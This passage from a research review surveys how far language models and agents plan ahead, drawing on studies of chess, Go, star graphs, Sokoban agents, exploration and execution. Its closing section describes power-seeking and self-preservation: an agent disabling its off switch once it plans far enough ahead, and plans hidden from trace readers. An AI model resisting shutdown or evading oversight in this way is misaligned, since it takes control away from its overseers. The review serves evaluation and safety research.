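Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, used lookahead in training instead. Their model, QUEEN, connects a small language model to a chess network that already plays very well without search. In each round of training, QUEEN proposes promising moves, analyses the positions they lead to, and combines the results into a new explanation of the original position. The researchers then train it to produce that explanation directly. After seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated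 rating rose from 1782 to 2697, compared with 2071 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Analysis of later positions evidently made QUEEN stronger at chess, although some of the gain may have come from Stockfish checking its candidate moves during training. The rating is weak evidence of whether the lines QUEEN writes during a game determine its moves. In an example from the paper, the explanation names the best move first and then gives the opponent's reply and the follow-up. A language model writes from left to right, so a line written after the move can only justify a choice already made. This fits the view that most of the playing strength comes from learning, with earlier search absorbed into the network.

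### Search structure in Go and mathematics

In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 600 Go problems in which one side must save or capture a group of stones, and extracted trees from the models' reasoning. The problems were presented with either four candidate moves or none. Besides accuracy, they computed a search-efficiency score from 0 to 100. Half of the score depends on how little of the tree goes to wrong first moves, and the rest on whether the model considers the correct move first or at least early. The table shows results for the easiest problems without candidates, where a level of depth can be a move or the judgement that ends a line.

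| System | Accuracy | Search efficiency | Greatest depth (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 46.6 | 3.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.8% | 26.4 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.0% | 19.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 15.8% | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| GLM-4.6V | 2.4% | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Monte Carlo tree search without a trained network | 5.0% | 13.1 | 4.8 |

Qwen searched deeper than Gemini but solved a quarter as many problems. Very shallow search was associated with very poor results, but beyond that level, deeper search was not associated with higher accuracy. Bai and colleagues conclude that the shape of the search tree matters less than whether effort goes to the right move. This agrees with the finding in four-in-a-row that depth does not predict winning. However, Gemini's trees come from summaries of its reasoning and may leave out deeper lines.

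Efficiency and accuracy are linked partly because of how the score is defined. A model that recognises the correct move will discuss it early and at length, so a high score may reflect knowledge of Go more than skill in organising a search. Bai and colleagues did not alter the traces, so they cannot tell whether devoting more effort to the right move would have produced more correct answers.

In the trees that Zeng and colleagues extracted from mathematical reasoning, each node is a partial solution and each edge leads to a step that builds on it. Depth therefore counts the steps in a derivation, not the predicted consequences of an action. The study also shows that accuracy doesn't capture differences in how models reach an answer. On a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four given numbers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 reached the same answer, but Claude followed a single path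 while DeepSeek-R1 tried several and backtracked.

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) sets a stricter standard for written search. A systematic exploration must move only between states the problem allows, reach a goal, and visit only states that help find the solution or rule out alternatives. These conditions test whether the written search is sound, but a sound search could still have no influence on the answer, so the pruning and resampling experiments are also needed.

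Some studies use the term "planning depth" much more loosely. *Can LLMs Play Ô Ăn Quan Game?* (2025), which tests models on a Vietnamese board game, defines it as the number of steps a model generates per move. By that measure, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct planned most deeply, with more than 250 steps for some moves. Chen and colleagues had to drop the same model from their analysis of decisions because it wrote too few usable search trees. The two studies used different games and prompts, but a long list of steps may contain no predictions of the opponent's replies.

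## How many steps networks plan internally

A language model that chooses its move without using the lookahead in its trace may still look ahead in its activations. Evaluators can cap the number of tokens a model writes or switch its reasoning off, but neither setting limits this latent planning, so they can't fully control depth. If latent planning reaches many steps, a test with reasoning switched off is not a test at depth zero, and someone who reads traces for signs of a harmful plan may find nothing. If it reaches only a few steps, the model has to write out any longer plan, where evaluators can see it.

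### A task that fixes the number of latent steps

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how far language models can plan in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. The task uses star graphs, in which several chains of equal length start from one central point. The model receives the starting point, a target at the end of one chain, and a shuffled list of links between numbered points. It must answer with only the first point on the path to the target.

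Suppose the links are 5–2, 2–8, 8–4, 5–7, 7–1 and 1–9, the start is 5 and the target is 4. Both 2 and 7 are linked to the start, and neither number indicates which branch leads to the target. The most efficient solution is to trace the chain backwards from 4 to 8 to 2, which is linked to the start. The researchers count this as three steps, the length of the chain. A model that cannot connect the target to the start can only guess among the branches. Tracing a chain is simpler than lookahead in a game, because the model does not have to predict how a position will change or compare the value of different outcomes.

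The researchers trained each model on chains of a single length and gave it only the correct answers. They could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, so they switched off its reasoning and put three solved examples in the prompt. The table shows the longest chain length at which each model did better than chance.

| Model | Training examples per setting | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 |
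| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | None (three examples in the prompt) | 7 |

GPT-4o is far larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, but it planned only two steps further. Giving the small transformer 32 layers instead of eight did not get it past three steps. Size helped more with breadth. The small transformer could not handle ten branches even at depth three, while the fine-tuned language models all could.

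### Discovering a strategy and executing it

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis distinguish between discovering a planning strategy and executing it. Discovery is hard in this task because tracing only part of a chain is no more accurate than guessing, so training does not reward partial progress. The models first learned to name any point next to the start, which is right as often as chance. Then they either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or never improved.

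Once a model had found the strategy, it could apply it to longer chains than it could have learned from directly. The best models trained on five-step chains stayed above chance on chains of up to eight steps, yet no model trained on six, seven or eight steps did better than guessing. When the fine-tuned models failed on longer chains, they often named a point further along the correct chain. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5 7B's errors, which suggests it traced the right chain but stopped too early.

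The difficulty disappeared when the researchers trained the language models to write out the chain. The models learned to do this within about 20 training updates and solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, almost perfectly.

The transformer architecture itself does not cause the limit. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis cite a 2025 study by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues in which small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems planned at least 15 latent steps almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues also trained their own small transformer to plan six steps on graphs with two branches, by teaching it to write out the chain and then gradually removing the written steps.

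The exact ceilings are also uncertain. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples per setting, and the researchers acknowledge that more data might have let it plan more steps. Results near the limit were also inconsistent. At five steps, Qwen3 32B learned to solve graphs with four or five branches but not the smaller graphs with two or three, so luck in training probably played a part.

Seven steps is a lower bound for GPT-5.4, since fine-tuning might have revealed more. The gain might be small, because in the four models tested both ways, fine-tuning added at most one step over putting examples in the prompt. The test for beating chance was also very strict for 100 problems per setting. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 passed that test only up to five steps, but at six steps it still answered about 207 of 500 problems correctly across the five branch counts, compared with about 138 expected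 from guessing.

These limits apply to a single forward pass. A model that writes a long answer makes one pass per token, and each pass can build on the text so far, even if that text is not labelled as reasoning. Telling a model to answer directly does not always stop it from writing out its reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B kept doing so when told not to, so the researchers excluded it from the tests that did not use fine-tuning.

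### Reading future steps from hidden states

Researchers also look for latent planning by training a second model, called a probe, to make predictions from a network's hidden states (its activations at each token). Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, built a probe called Tele-Lens. It transforms the hidden state at one token and passes the result through the language model's own output layer to predict one of the next eight tokens or the final answer. A variant predicts the total length of the reasoning. They applied Tele-Lens to reasoning traces on 12 tasks from Qwen3-32B and from a 7B model they had trained on those tasks.

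The probes could predict only a short way ahead. For the 7B model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but not for later ones. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. Two tokens are usually less than one step of reasoning, so this result is not comparable with the seven steps in the star graphs. Predicting exact tokens is also a demanding test, because a model could represent its next step before the wording is fixed.

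The probe for the final answer avoids the problem of wording. In the Parity task, a model determines whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. With one digit left to count, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, no better than chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the 7B model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The probe showed no sign that either model had counted even the last digit in advance.

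Parity was also an exception to the short horizon, as was Cycle, a task that asks whether two points lie on the same loop. In both, the probe could predict the 7B model's tokens further ahead. The traces for these tasks follow a regular pattern, which may explain the result even if the model did not plan its answer. On knowledge questions, the probe could often guess the final answer from the first few tokens, but it was less accurate than the model's direct answers. Xu, Yu and colleagues regard these early signals as a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan.

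### What a probe can and cannot prove

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain information about a future step, but not that the network planned that step. Xu, Yu and colleagues could predict the length of Parity traces well from the first hidden states, but the probe may have picked up the length of the question rather than a plan for the whole trace, because longer inputs lead to longer traces in this task. The predictions were poor in Cycle, where the length of the input does not indicate the length of the trace.

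A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may store the information in a form the probe cannot read. Altering the activations can show whether the network uses what a probe detects, but a network that does use it may still be following one stored plan without having compared it with others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which generates several plans, evaluates them and picks the best.

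### Internal plans in a Sokoban agent

The strongest evidence of latent planning comes from a much smaller network. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban without a search program or a built-in world model. Its network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly and keeps a memory between runs. It runs its three layers three times before each move.

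The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the activations for that square, yet it did far better than a probe that used the board itself. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent formed a new one. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent adapted less reliably and sometimes kept to the longer route.

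Bush and colleagues then altered the plans that the probes detect and found that the agent acts on them. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the activation pattern that the probe reads as "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for a move towards the long route at its start. With these changes in the final layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of trials, compared with 27.8% with random patterns. In levels where it had to push a box the long way round, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

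A further test varied how far ahead the agent had to look. Each level had a corridor with a box and a target at the far end, and another target at the entrance with a box beside it. Pushing that second box straight onto its target looked like progress but blocked the corridor, making the level unsolvable. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to five "thinking steps" before its first move, while its network kept running. To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was two squares long, one at six squares, two at ten and three at fourteen. In the longest corridors, the probes showed a route growing backwards from the far end. When the route reached the entrance, the agent changed its first move.

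So this network plans further ahead when it has more time to compute, without producing any written reasoning. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained an agent of the same kind and could predict over 90% of its box movements 50 steps in advance. They found no clear evidence that the network held competing plans at once or assigned each a value, so this result does not mean a planning depth of 50 in the sense of a tree search. The network does seem to reject routes that will not work. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced part of the mechanism. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a planned route, erase its last few steps and let another route form.

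The agent also sometimes gained extra computation by walking in a circle early in a level without touching a box. Its plan improved faster than usual while it circled. When Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues gave it six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. An evaluator therefore could not control how long this agent planned before its first important move just by giving it no thinking steps.

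### Learned lookahead in chess networks

Researchers have found a shorter form of latent lookahead in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with tree search, but the researchers examined the network alone, which takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing activations on the square where that later move would end had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. The researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary games.

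*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves. The signal for the seventh move was weak, and the effects varied greatly with the type of position. Cruz found evidence that the network considers alternatives, since disrupting the squares in one good line often made it switch to another. Probes could also detect the opponent's replies, but altering the activations on the squares for those replies had no clear direct effect, so it is unclear how the network uses that information.

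*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that on some puzzles, Leela's learned preferences override the lookahead in its activations and decide the move instead.

### Whether depth still varies mainly in the written trace

Planning depth in today's general-purpose language models probably still varies mainly in their written reasoning. On star graphs, the best models managed seven or eight steps without writing them out, while much weaker models managed 20 when they did write them out.

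Seven steps is still not negligible, since the search trees that Chen and colleagues extracted from four-in-a-row traces were on average less than two moves deep. Simulating a move on a board is probably harder than following a link in a graph, but a model might still look that far ahead without writing out its reasoning. A test with reasoning switched off is therefore better described as having a low, unknown planning depth than a depth of zero. Evaluators can estimate that depth by giving the model increasingly long problems in the relevant domain, with reasoning off, and finding the length at which its accuracy falls to chance.

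The conclusion would change if a language model solved much longer problems in a single pass. This could happen unintentionally, because ordinary training data mixes easy and hard problems, and small transformers trained on such a mixture reached 15 steps. The conclusion would also change if developers widely adopted models that reason in their hidden states instead of in text. Like the Sokoban agent, such a model could plan further ahead when it ran for longer, and a cap on tokens would not prevent this. The most direct evidence would come from repeating the Sokoban experiment on a language model, if researchers found a distant step in its activations, altered it, and changed what the model did next.

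## Sampling, exploration and execution as rival explanations

An agent that fails a long task may have planned too few steps ahead. It may also have needed more attempts, missed a fact about its environment, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. The failed run can look the same in every case, and all four problems tend to get worse as tasks grow longer. To find the cause, an evaluator has to change one factor while holding the others fixed.

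### Depth and repeated attempts at equal compute

Sampling more attempts and ranking them by outcome can substitute for lookahead if the policy sometimes picks the right first action. If a myopic agent never picks that action, more attempts won't help, and the agent has to evaluate its actions differently. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by comparing more attempts with deeper search at equal compute.

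Snell, Lee and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024). They had a language model solve competition mathematics problems, used a process reward model to choose among its outputs, and compared best-of-N selection, beam search and lookahead search. Lookahead search ranks partial solutions, as beam search does, but it first has the model continue each one for up to k more steps and uses the reward model's score at the end of that continuation.

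Those continuations use compute, so Snell and colleagues counted k + 1 generations for each candidate with k steps of lookahead. A budget of 64 generations therefore allows 64 candidates without lookahead but only 16 with three steps of it. At equal budgets, lookahead search generally did worse than beam search and best-of-N selection. Beam search beat best-of-N at small budgets but lost that advantage at large ones.

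The result shows that lookahead was a poor use of compute with this scorer, not that it is useless in mathematics. The reward model had learned to predict whether a partial solution would end in a correct answer, so it already served as a value function, and looking further ahead adds little when the value function is good. Each continuation was also a single line of reasoning, which makes the method closer to a rollout than to true lookahead.

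Later methods allocate compute adaptively during the search. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki et al., 2025) describes a tree search that uses feedback, such as test results, to choose at each node between generating a new answer and refining an existing one. It outperformed repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search on coding and engineering tasks. "Deeper" here means more rounds of revision. A model can revise a program five times without predicting the consequences of any action, so the study compares serial with parallel scaling and does not measure planning depth.

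Some agents described as searching are mostly sampling. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested one such agent in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare*. It writes several plans, carries out each in the environment, and has a language model pick the best run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it solved 92% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 48% for an agent that wrote one plan and then acted step by step.

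This gap is weak evidence about lookahead, because the search agent had several real attempts at each task. Another of the researchers' agents, which splits a task into subgoals and doesn't search, solved 84% in a single run and 96% with three retries. The comparison favours the retries, since one success is enough, whereas the search agent depends on the language model to pick the right run. Even so, most of the 44-point gap disappears without any search.

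### When a good option exists but the agent does not pick it

More attempts help only if one of them is good and the agent can recognise it. *Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured these two conditions separately for Cosmos Policy, a world action model that controls a robot in simulated kitchens. A world action model is a network that outputs a sequence of actions together with a predicted image of the result.

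The researchers sampled 16 action sequences at each of 64 saved states. They ran each sequence from its saved state, then let the same policy finish the task. They could then see which sequences led to success and calculate how often a perfect selector would succeed.

| How the agent chooses among 16 sequences | Success |
|---|---|
| Perfect selector, which knows the outcomes | 59.4% |
| The network's own value estimate | 51.6% |
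| Random choice | 50.2% |
| A vision-language model judging progress | 50.0% |
| Similarity between the current and predicted images | 50.0% |

The value estimate captured about 15% of the possible gain, and the uncertainty range for its improvement over random choice includes zero. Selection was therefore a serious limit where the choice mattered, but it mattered at only 13 of the 64 states. The figures imply that all 16 sequences succeeded at 25 of the other states and all 16 failed at the remaining 26, so no selector could have changed the results there.

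These numbers also imply that longer rollouts at that one decision could have gained at most 9.2 points over random choice. A perfect selector picks the same sequence as a perfect simulator that follows each one to the end of the task, with the usual policy making the later choices. Some of that gain may be out of reach, because a small difference between two sequences can change the outcome much later in ways that no real predictor could foresee. Lookahead that also improved the later choices could gain more, as could a better set of candidates.

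Choosing more varied candidates didn't make it more likely that at least one would succeed. In a separate test on 48 states, Yuan and colleagues chose four or eight of 32 sequences so that the actions differed as much as possible. At least one candidate succeeded in 72.9% of states with four sequences and 77.1% with eight, the same as when they took the sequences in the order the network produced them.

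Repeating the whole task also had limits. The policy attempted each of 720 scenes 16 times. It succeeded on the first run in 64.3% of scenes and at least once in 77.4%. If every scene had been equally hard, 16 runs would have solved practically all of them, but the policy failed every run in 22.6% of scenes. Evaluators should test deeper planning or a different policy on those scenes, because more sampling will probably help little.

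### Scoring what an agent has discovered

An agent's score may not reveal how well it explores, since it can learn a great deal in an episode that earns it little. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, therefore score discovery separately from earnings. After each episode, they take the agent's record of what it has seen and calculate the most that a perfect planner could earn with that knowledge alone. This splits the missing reward into two parts:

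exploration gap = R\* − R_known

exploitation gap = R_known − R

R\* is the highest possible return, R_known is the return a perfect planner would earn with only the agent's knowledge, and R is the return the agent earned. The two gaps, R\* − R_known and R_known − R, add up to the total missing reward, R\* − R.

In an example from the paper, the highest possible return is 15. The agent earns 9 in one episode, which is the most its knowledge allows, so the missing 6 is all exploration gap. In the next episode, it tries an unknown path and earns 3, but a perfect planner could now earn 12 with what the agent has seen. The exploration gap has halved from 6 to 3, even though the missing reward has doubled from 6 to 12. An evaluator who looked only at returns would conclude the agent had got worse.

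Grams and colleagues applied the method to mazes and grids of rooms containing balls worth different amounts. An agent could collect up to three balls per episode within a limited number of moves. Most of the language models explored poorly, and they covered a smaller share of the space in larger environments. Models with stronger reasoning tended to explore better.

That last pattern makes the diagnosis harder, because exploration can itself require planning. To inspect a distant room, an agent has to choose a route that may give no reward for several moves, and an agent that looks only one move ahead may never set out. The exploration gap measures how much reward the agent lost through missing knowledge, but doesn't show whether the agent failed to seek that knowledge or failed to plan how to get it.

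A large exploitation gap could also mean that an agent willingly gave up reward to learn more, since the researchers told the agents to explore. To measure planning, an evaluator could add a final episode in which the agent's only instruction is to earn as much reward as possible. Any exploitation gap in that episode would come from poor planning or poor execution. Measuring the gap also requires a program that can find the best plan from partial knowledge, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most realistic environments.

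### What the OdysseyArena failure labels measure

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *OdysseyArena* that weak exploration limits current agents far more than weak planning does. Their benchmark has four environments with hidden rules that the agent must work out by acting. In one, a light switch works only when certain other lights are on or off, and the agent has 200 steps to turn on every light. The others involve installing compatible software packages, trading shares and running a power grid.

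The researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the strongest model they tested overall, and labelled the causes by hand. They found exploration problems in 38 runs, memory problems in 27, repetition of failed actions in 13 and planning problems in two. A run could receive several labels, so the counts don't establish which problem made a run fail.

The labels also don't measure planning depth. Xu and colleagues describe the exploration failures as agents settling early on a poor strategy without testing hypotheses systematically. They conclude from the rarity of planning failures that forming high-level plans is not the main bottleneck. But an agent that never works out a series of switches to tell two possible rules apart would fit the exploration label, even if it failed because it didn't look far enough ahead to design the experiment. An agent can also write a sensible high-level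 plan and still choose each action without looking far ahead. The count of two planning failures in 47 is therefore weak evidence that the agent planned deeply enough.

The set-up may have added to the exploration and memory problems, because the prompt at each step contained the agent's past actions and their results but not its earlier reasoning. An agent that had planned a series of experiments had to reconstruct the plan at the next step from that record alone.

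A control experiment gives better evidence because it changed what the agents knew. The researchers told the agents the hidden rules and ran the tasks again.

| Environment | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, rules hidden | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, rules given | GPT-5, rules hidden | GPT-5, rules given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights (success) | 44.2% | 100% | 28.3% | 100% |
| Software packages (success) | 65.8% | 96.7% | 62.5% | 96.7% |
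| Share trading (profit) | 67.7% | 135.5% | 17.3% | 132.0% |
| Power grid (success) | 30.0% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 13.3% |

In the first two environments, both models planned and acted well enough to solve nearly every task once they knew the rules. This is strong evidence that missing knowledge caused most of those failures. It doesn't show whether the models failed to discover the rules or forgot them, because putting the rules in the prompt fixes both problems. Memory probably played a part, since Gemini's success rate on the software tasks rose from 65.8% to 76.7% when the researchers cut the history in its prompt from 200 turns to 100.

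On the power grid, by contrast, each model solved fewer tasks with the rules than without them. Gemini's drop was four tasks in 30 and may be chance, but knowing the rules clearly did not solve the problem. The agent has to meet demand for 120 days, store energy in a battery and stay within limits on emissions and stability. Shallow planning or errors in execution could explain the failures. An evaluator could test these explanations by giving the agent the rules and a simulator, then varying only the number of days it simulates before each decision.

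The results on the lights tasks also show that removing one limit can expose another. With the rules in its prompt, gpt-oss-120b solved 36.7% of the tasks at low reasoning effort and 100% at medium effort. The weights and the information were the same at both levels, so the improvement came from more reasoning. However, greater effort can mean more checking as well as more lookahead.

Some benchmarks make these causes harder to separate. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents retail tasks and 1,665 software tools, which they had to search to find the ones they needed. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks normally, about 30% when the researchers blocked all but one route to the answer, and 11.4% when only the longest route remained. A longer route requires the agent to find more tools, plan more steps and carry out more calls without error. The drop shows that agents recover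 poorly from blocked paths, but not which of these demands is responsible.

### Carrying out a plan that is already correct

An agent can know the rules, choose the right plan and still fail to carry it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues test execution separately by giving the model both the rules and the plan. They provide a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn they name some of the words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The model doesn't need to discover anything or compare alternative actions.

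Errors compound here as they do along a simulated path. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it succeeds half the time at a length of

T = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task falls to about 50% at 69 steps when p is 99% and at 693 steps when p is 99.9%. An observer who saw only that success fell as tasks became longer could easily blame shallow planning instead of execution errors.

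In the experiments, accuracy per step also fell during the run, partly because models made more mistakes when their context contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models completed more steps but still had this problem, whereas models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Reasoning at test time can therefore improve performance on a task that needs no lookahead. An evaluator who gives a model more tokens and sees it succeed on longer tasks cannot assume that it planned further ahead.

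### Departing from declared plans

Real agents usually write their own plans, and they often don't follow them. In the study by Oota and colleagues, three language models each wrote a plan and then received it in their prompt while they acted step by step. A program checked whether the agent carried out every declared step in order, allowing other actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, they did so in 42% to 68% of runs.

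Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, and 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. A constant chance of missing each step would roughly explain DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 37% to 21%, but not Gemma-4-26B's much steeper fall from 50% to 5%. The exact rates are uncertain because the program's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of two human annotators, who agreed with each other only slightly better.

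An agent may be right to depart from its plan if it learns something on the way that makes the plan obsolete, and an agent that faithfully follows a bad plan will fail. Better evidence that execution matters comes from changing how agents carry out plans of similar quality. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek succeeded 48% of the time when it merely had the plan in its prompt, and 63% when a program made it complete one step at a time and revise the remaining steps. A language model gave the plans an average rating of 2.84 out of 3 in both cases. Part of the gain may come from the regular replanning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of faithful execution.

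### Actions that the rules do not allow

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) checked every action against an exact model of the task, which was hidden from the agents. The 50 tasks include stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds, and ten have no solution. In the offline tests, a language model read a full description of the task and wrote a complete plan. In the online tests, it acted one step at a time and could request the current state at any time. An illegal action ended the attempt.

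The best offline system solved 78% of the solvable tasks, and the best online agent solved 40%. An online agent could have read the description, written the whole plan and then carried it out within its step limit, so the environment did not cause the gap. Only 7% of the agents' actions followed a fresh check of the state.

Forbidden actions appeared in 89% of the failed offline plans and ended 84% of the failed online attempts. Under every prompting method, no more than 9% of offline plans used only allowed actions and still missed the goal. These agents often didn't know what they could do next, which is a different problem from failing to foresee a distant consequence. However, an agent may make a short-sighted choice, get stuck and then try a forbidden action, so some of these failures could still begin with shallow planning.

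Explicit search did not help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the language model extends partial plans, rates them and keeps the best. They searched six levels deep, adding one to three actions at each level. The method lowered success for three of the four models and used about 22 times as many tokens as asking for a plan directly. With only 40 solvable tasks, none of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The results were probably poor because the same model tracked the state and rated the plans. If it overlooks a forbidden action, each deeper level builds on a state that cannot occur.

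All four models were older and had not been trained in long reasoning, so the failure rates may not apply to current systems. The test can still help separate the causes. If a program rejected forbidden actions before they took effect and success rose sharply, poor tracking of the state would explain the original failures. If the agents with this check wandered among allowed actions without reaching the goal, the evaluator would have reason to test deeper lookahead. The researchers recommend such a check but did not measure whether agents recover when they have one.

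### How long to act before planning again

"Depth" can also refer to execution. *PACE* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) uses "execution depth" for the number of actions an agent carries out before it observes the result and decides again. Model predictive control also requires choosing this replanning interval. In Sokoban, an agent that commits to four moves may push a box into a corner before it notices that it has miscounted.

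PACE is a vision-language model with seven billion parameters and two added components. One always proposes eight actions, and the other decides whether to carry out the first one, two, four or all eight. The researchers limited the number of decisions per task and compared PACE with versions of the same trained model that always carried out a fixed number of actions. They chose the best fixed number for each setting after seeing the results.

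| Setting | Best fixed commitment | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding Puzzle | 45.3% | 60.9% |
| Sokoban | 32.8% | 35.9% |
| ALFWorld, familiar rooms | 45.7% | 54.3% |
| ALFWorld, new rooms | 38.5% | 48.7% |
| ScienceWorld, short tasks | 34.8% | 44.9% |
| ScienceWorld, medium tasks | 58.2% | 69.1% |
| ScienceWorld, long tasks | 44.3% | 57.4% |

PACE succeeded more often in every setting and used fewer decisions on average. The conditions differed in how many of the proposed actions the model carried out before its next observation. The model proposed eight actions in every condition, so the gain does not come from planning further ahead. It also wrote no predictions of the actions' outcomes, so its planning depth, if any, is latent and unknown.

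The comparison probably overstates PACE's advantage somewhat, because the model was trained with variable commitments and then tested with fixed ones. Before that stage of training, a fixed commitment had reached 48.4% on Sliding Puzzle and 34.4% on Sokoban, both higher than the fixed results in the table. Measured against those earlier scores, PACE gains 12.5 points on Sliding Puzzle and 1.5 on Sokoban. The limit on decisions also matters, because an agent that gets six decisions and takes one action per decision cannot finish a puzzle that needs seven moves, however well it plans.

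Li and colleagues' results are therefore a warning for anyone who tests planning depth. If one agent plans eight steps and carries out all eight, while another plans one step and carries it out, they differ both in planning depth and in how often they replan. To isolate depth, the evaluator should have both agents replan after every action.

### Interventions that separate the four causes

An agent may have more than one of these problems, and fixing only one may then appear to achieve nothing. In the three-action example, an agent that counts only immediate rewards and has never seen the reward of 10 after action B needs both a second step of lookahead and knowledge of that reward. If the evaluator supplied only one, the agent would do no better, and the lack of that factor would seem not to have contributed to the failure. Evaluators should therefore also test the interventions in pairs,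 especially depth together with knowledge of the rules.

| Diagnosis | Intervention that isolates it | Result if the diagnosis is correct |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plans too few steps ahead | Supply an accurate simulator and increase only the number of simulated steps, with the same candidate actions, scorer and replanning interval | Success rises once the search reaches the consequence that separates the actions, and shallow attempts using equal compute do not match it |
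| The agent makes too few attempts or selects badly | Draw more attempts at the same depth, then choose among them both with the usual scorer and with known outcomes | Success rises with the number of attempts when outcomes are known, and a large gap between the two ways of choosing points to selection |
| The agent explores too little | Supply the hidden rules or a complete map without changing depth, attempts or reasoning budget | Success rises at the original depth, as it did for the lights in OdysseyArena |
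| The agent carries out its plan badly | Supply a correct plan, then repeat the test with a program that corrects each wrong action | Failures persist with the correct plan and increase with task length, then largely disappear with the corrections |

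## How longer deliberation changes safety results

A safety evaluation tests whether a system does anything harmful, which may have little to do with whether it completes its task. Looking further ahead could make harm more likely, because an agent that foresees more consequences may find that extra resources or freedom from correction would serve its goal. Longer deliberation could also make a system safer by giving it time to recognize a trick or apply a rule. Experiments have found both improvements and declines in safety, but most of them varied the number of tokens or the search budget, not how many steps ahead the system looked.

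### How foresight could lead to power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) gives a detailed version of the worry, which concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as hacking or scientific research. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that they can use that model to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a system could predict, about as accurately as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

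Carlsmith's central hypothesis, instrumental convergence, is that if such a system plans in pursuit of an objective its designers did not intend, it will by default also seek power they did not intend it to have, because power helps with almost any objective. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system that runs an electricity grid has a flawed objective and cuts off one town during certain storms. The system does this harm with power it already has. The danger would be much greater if it also hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when people tried to take back control of the grid.

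Planning depth matters to this argument because gaining power often lowers reward at first and raises it only later. Suppose an agent earns one point per step, and its operator will turn it off after ten steps. On the first step only, it can disable the off switch instead of earning a point, which lets it keep working after step ten. An agent that plans ten or fewer steps ahead, without discounting or a value function, leaves the switch alone because disabling it would only lose a point. With eleven steps of planning the two options tie, and with twelve the agent disables the switch.

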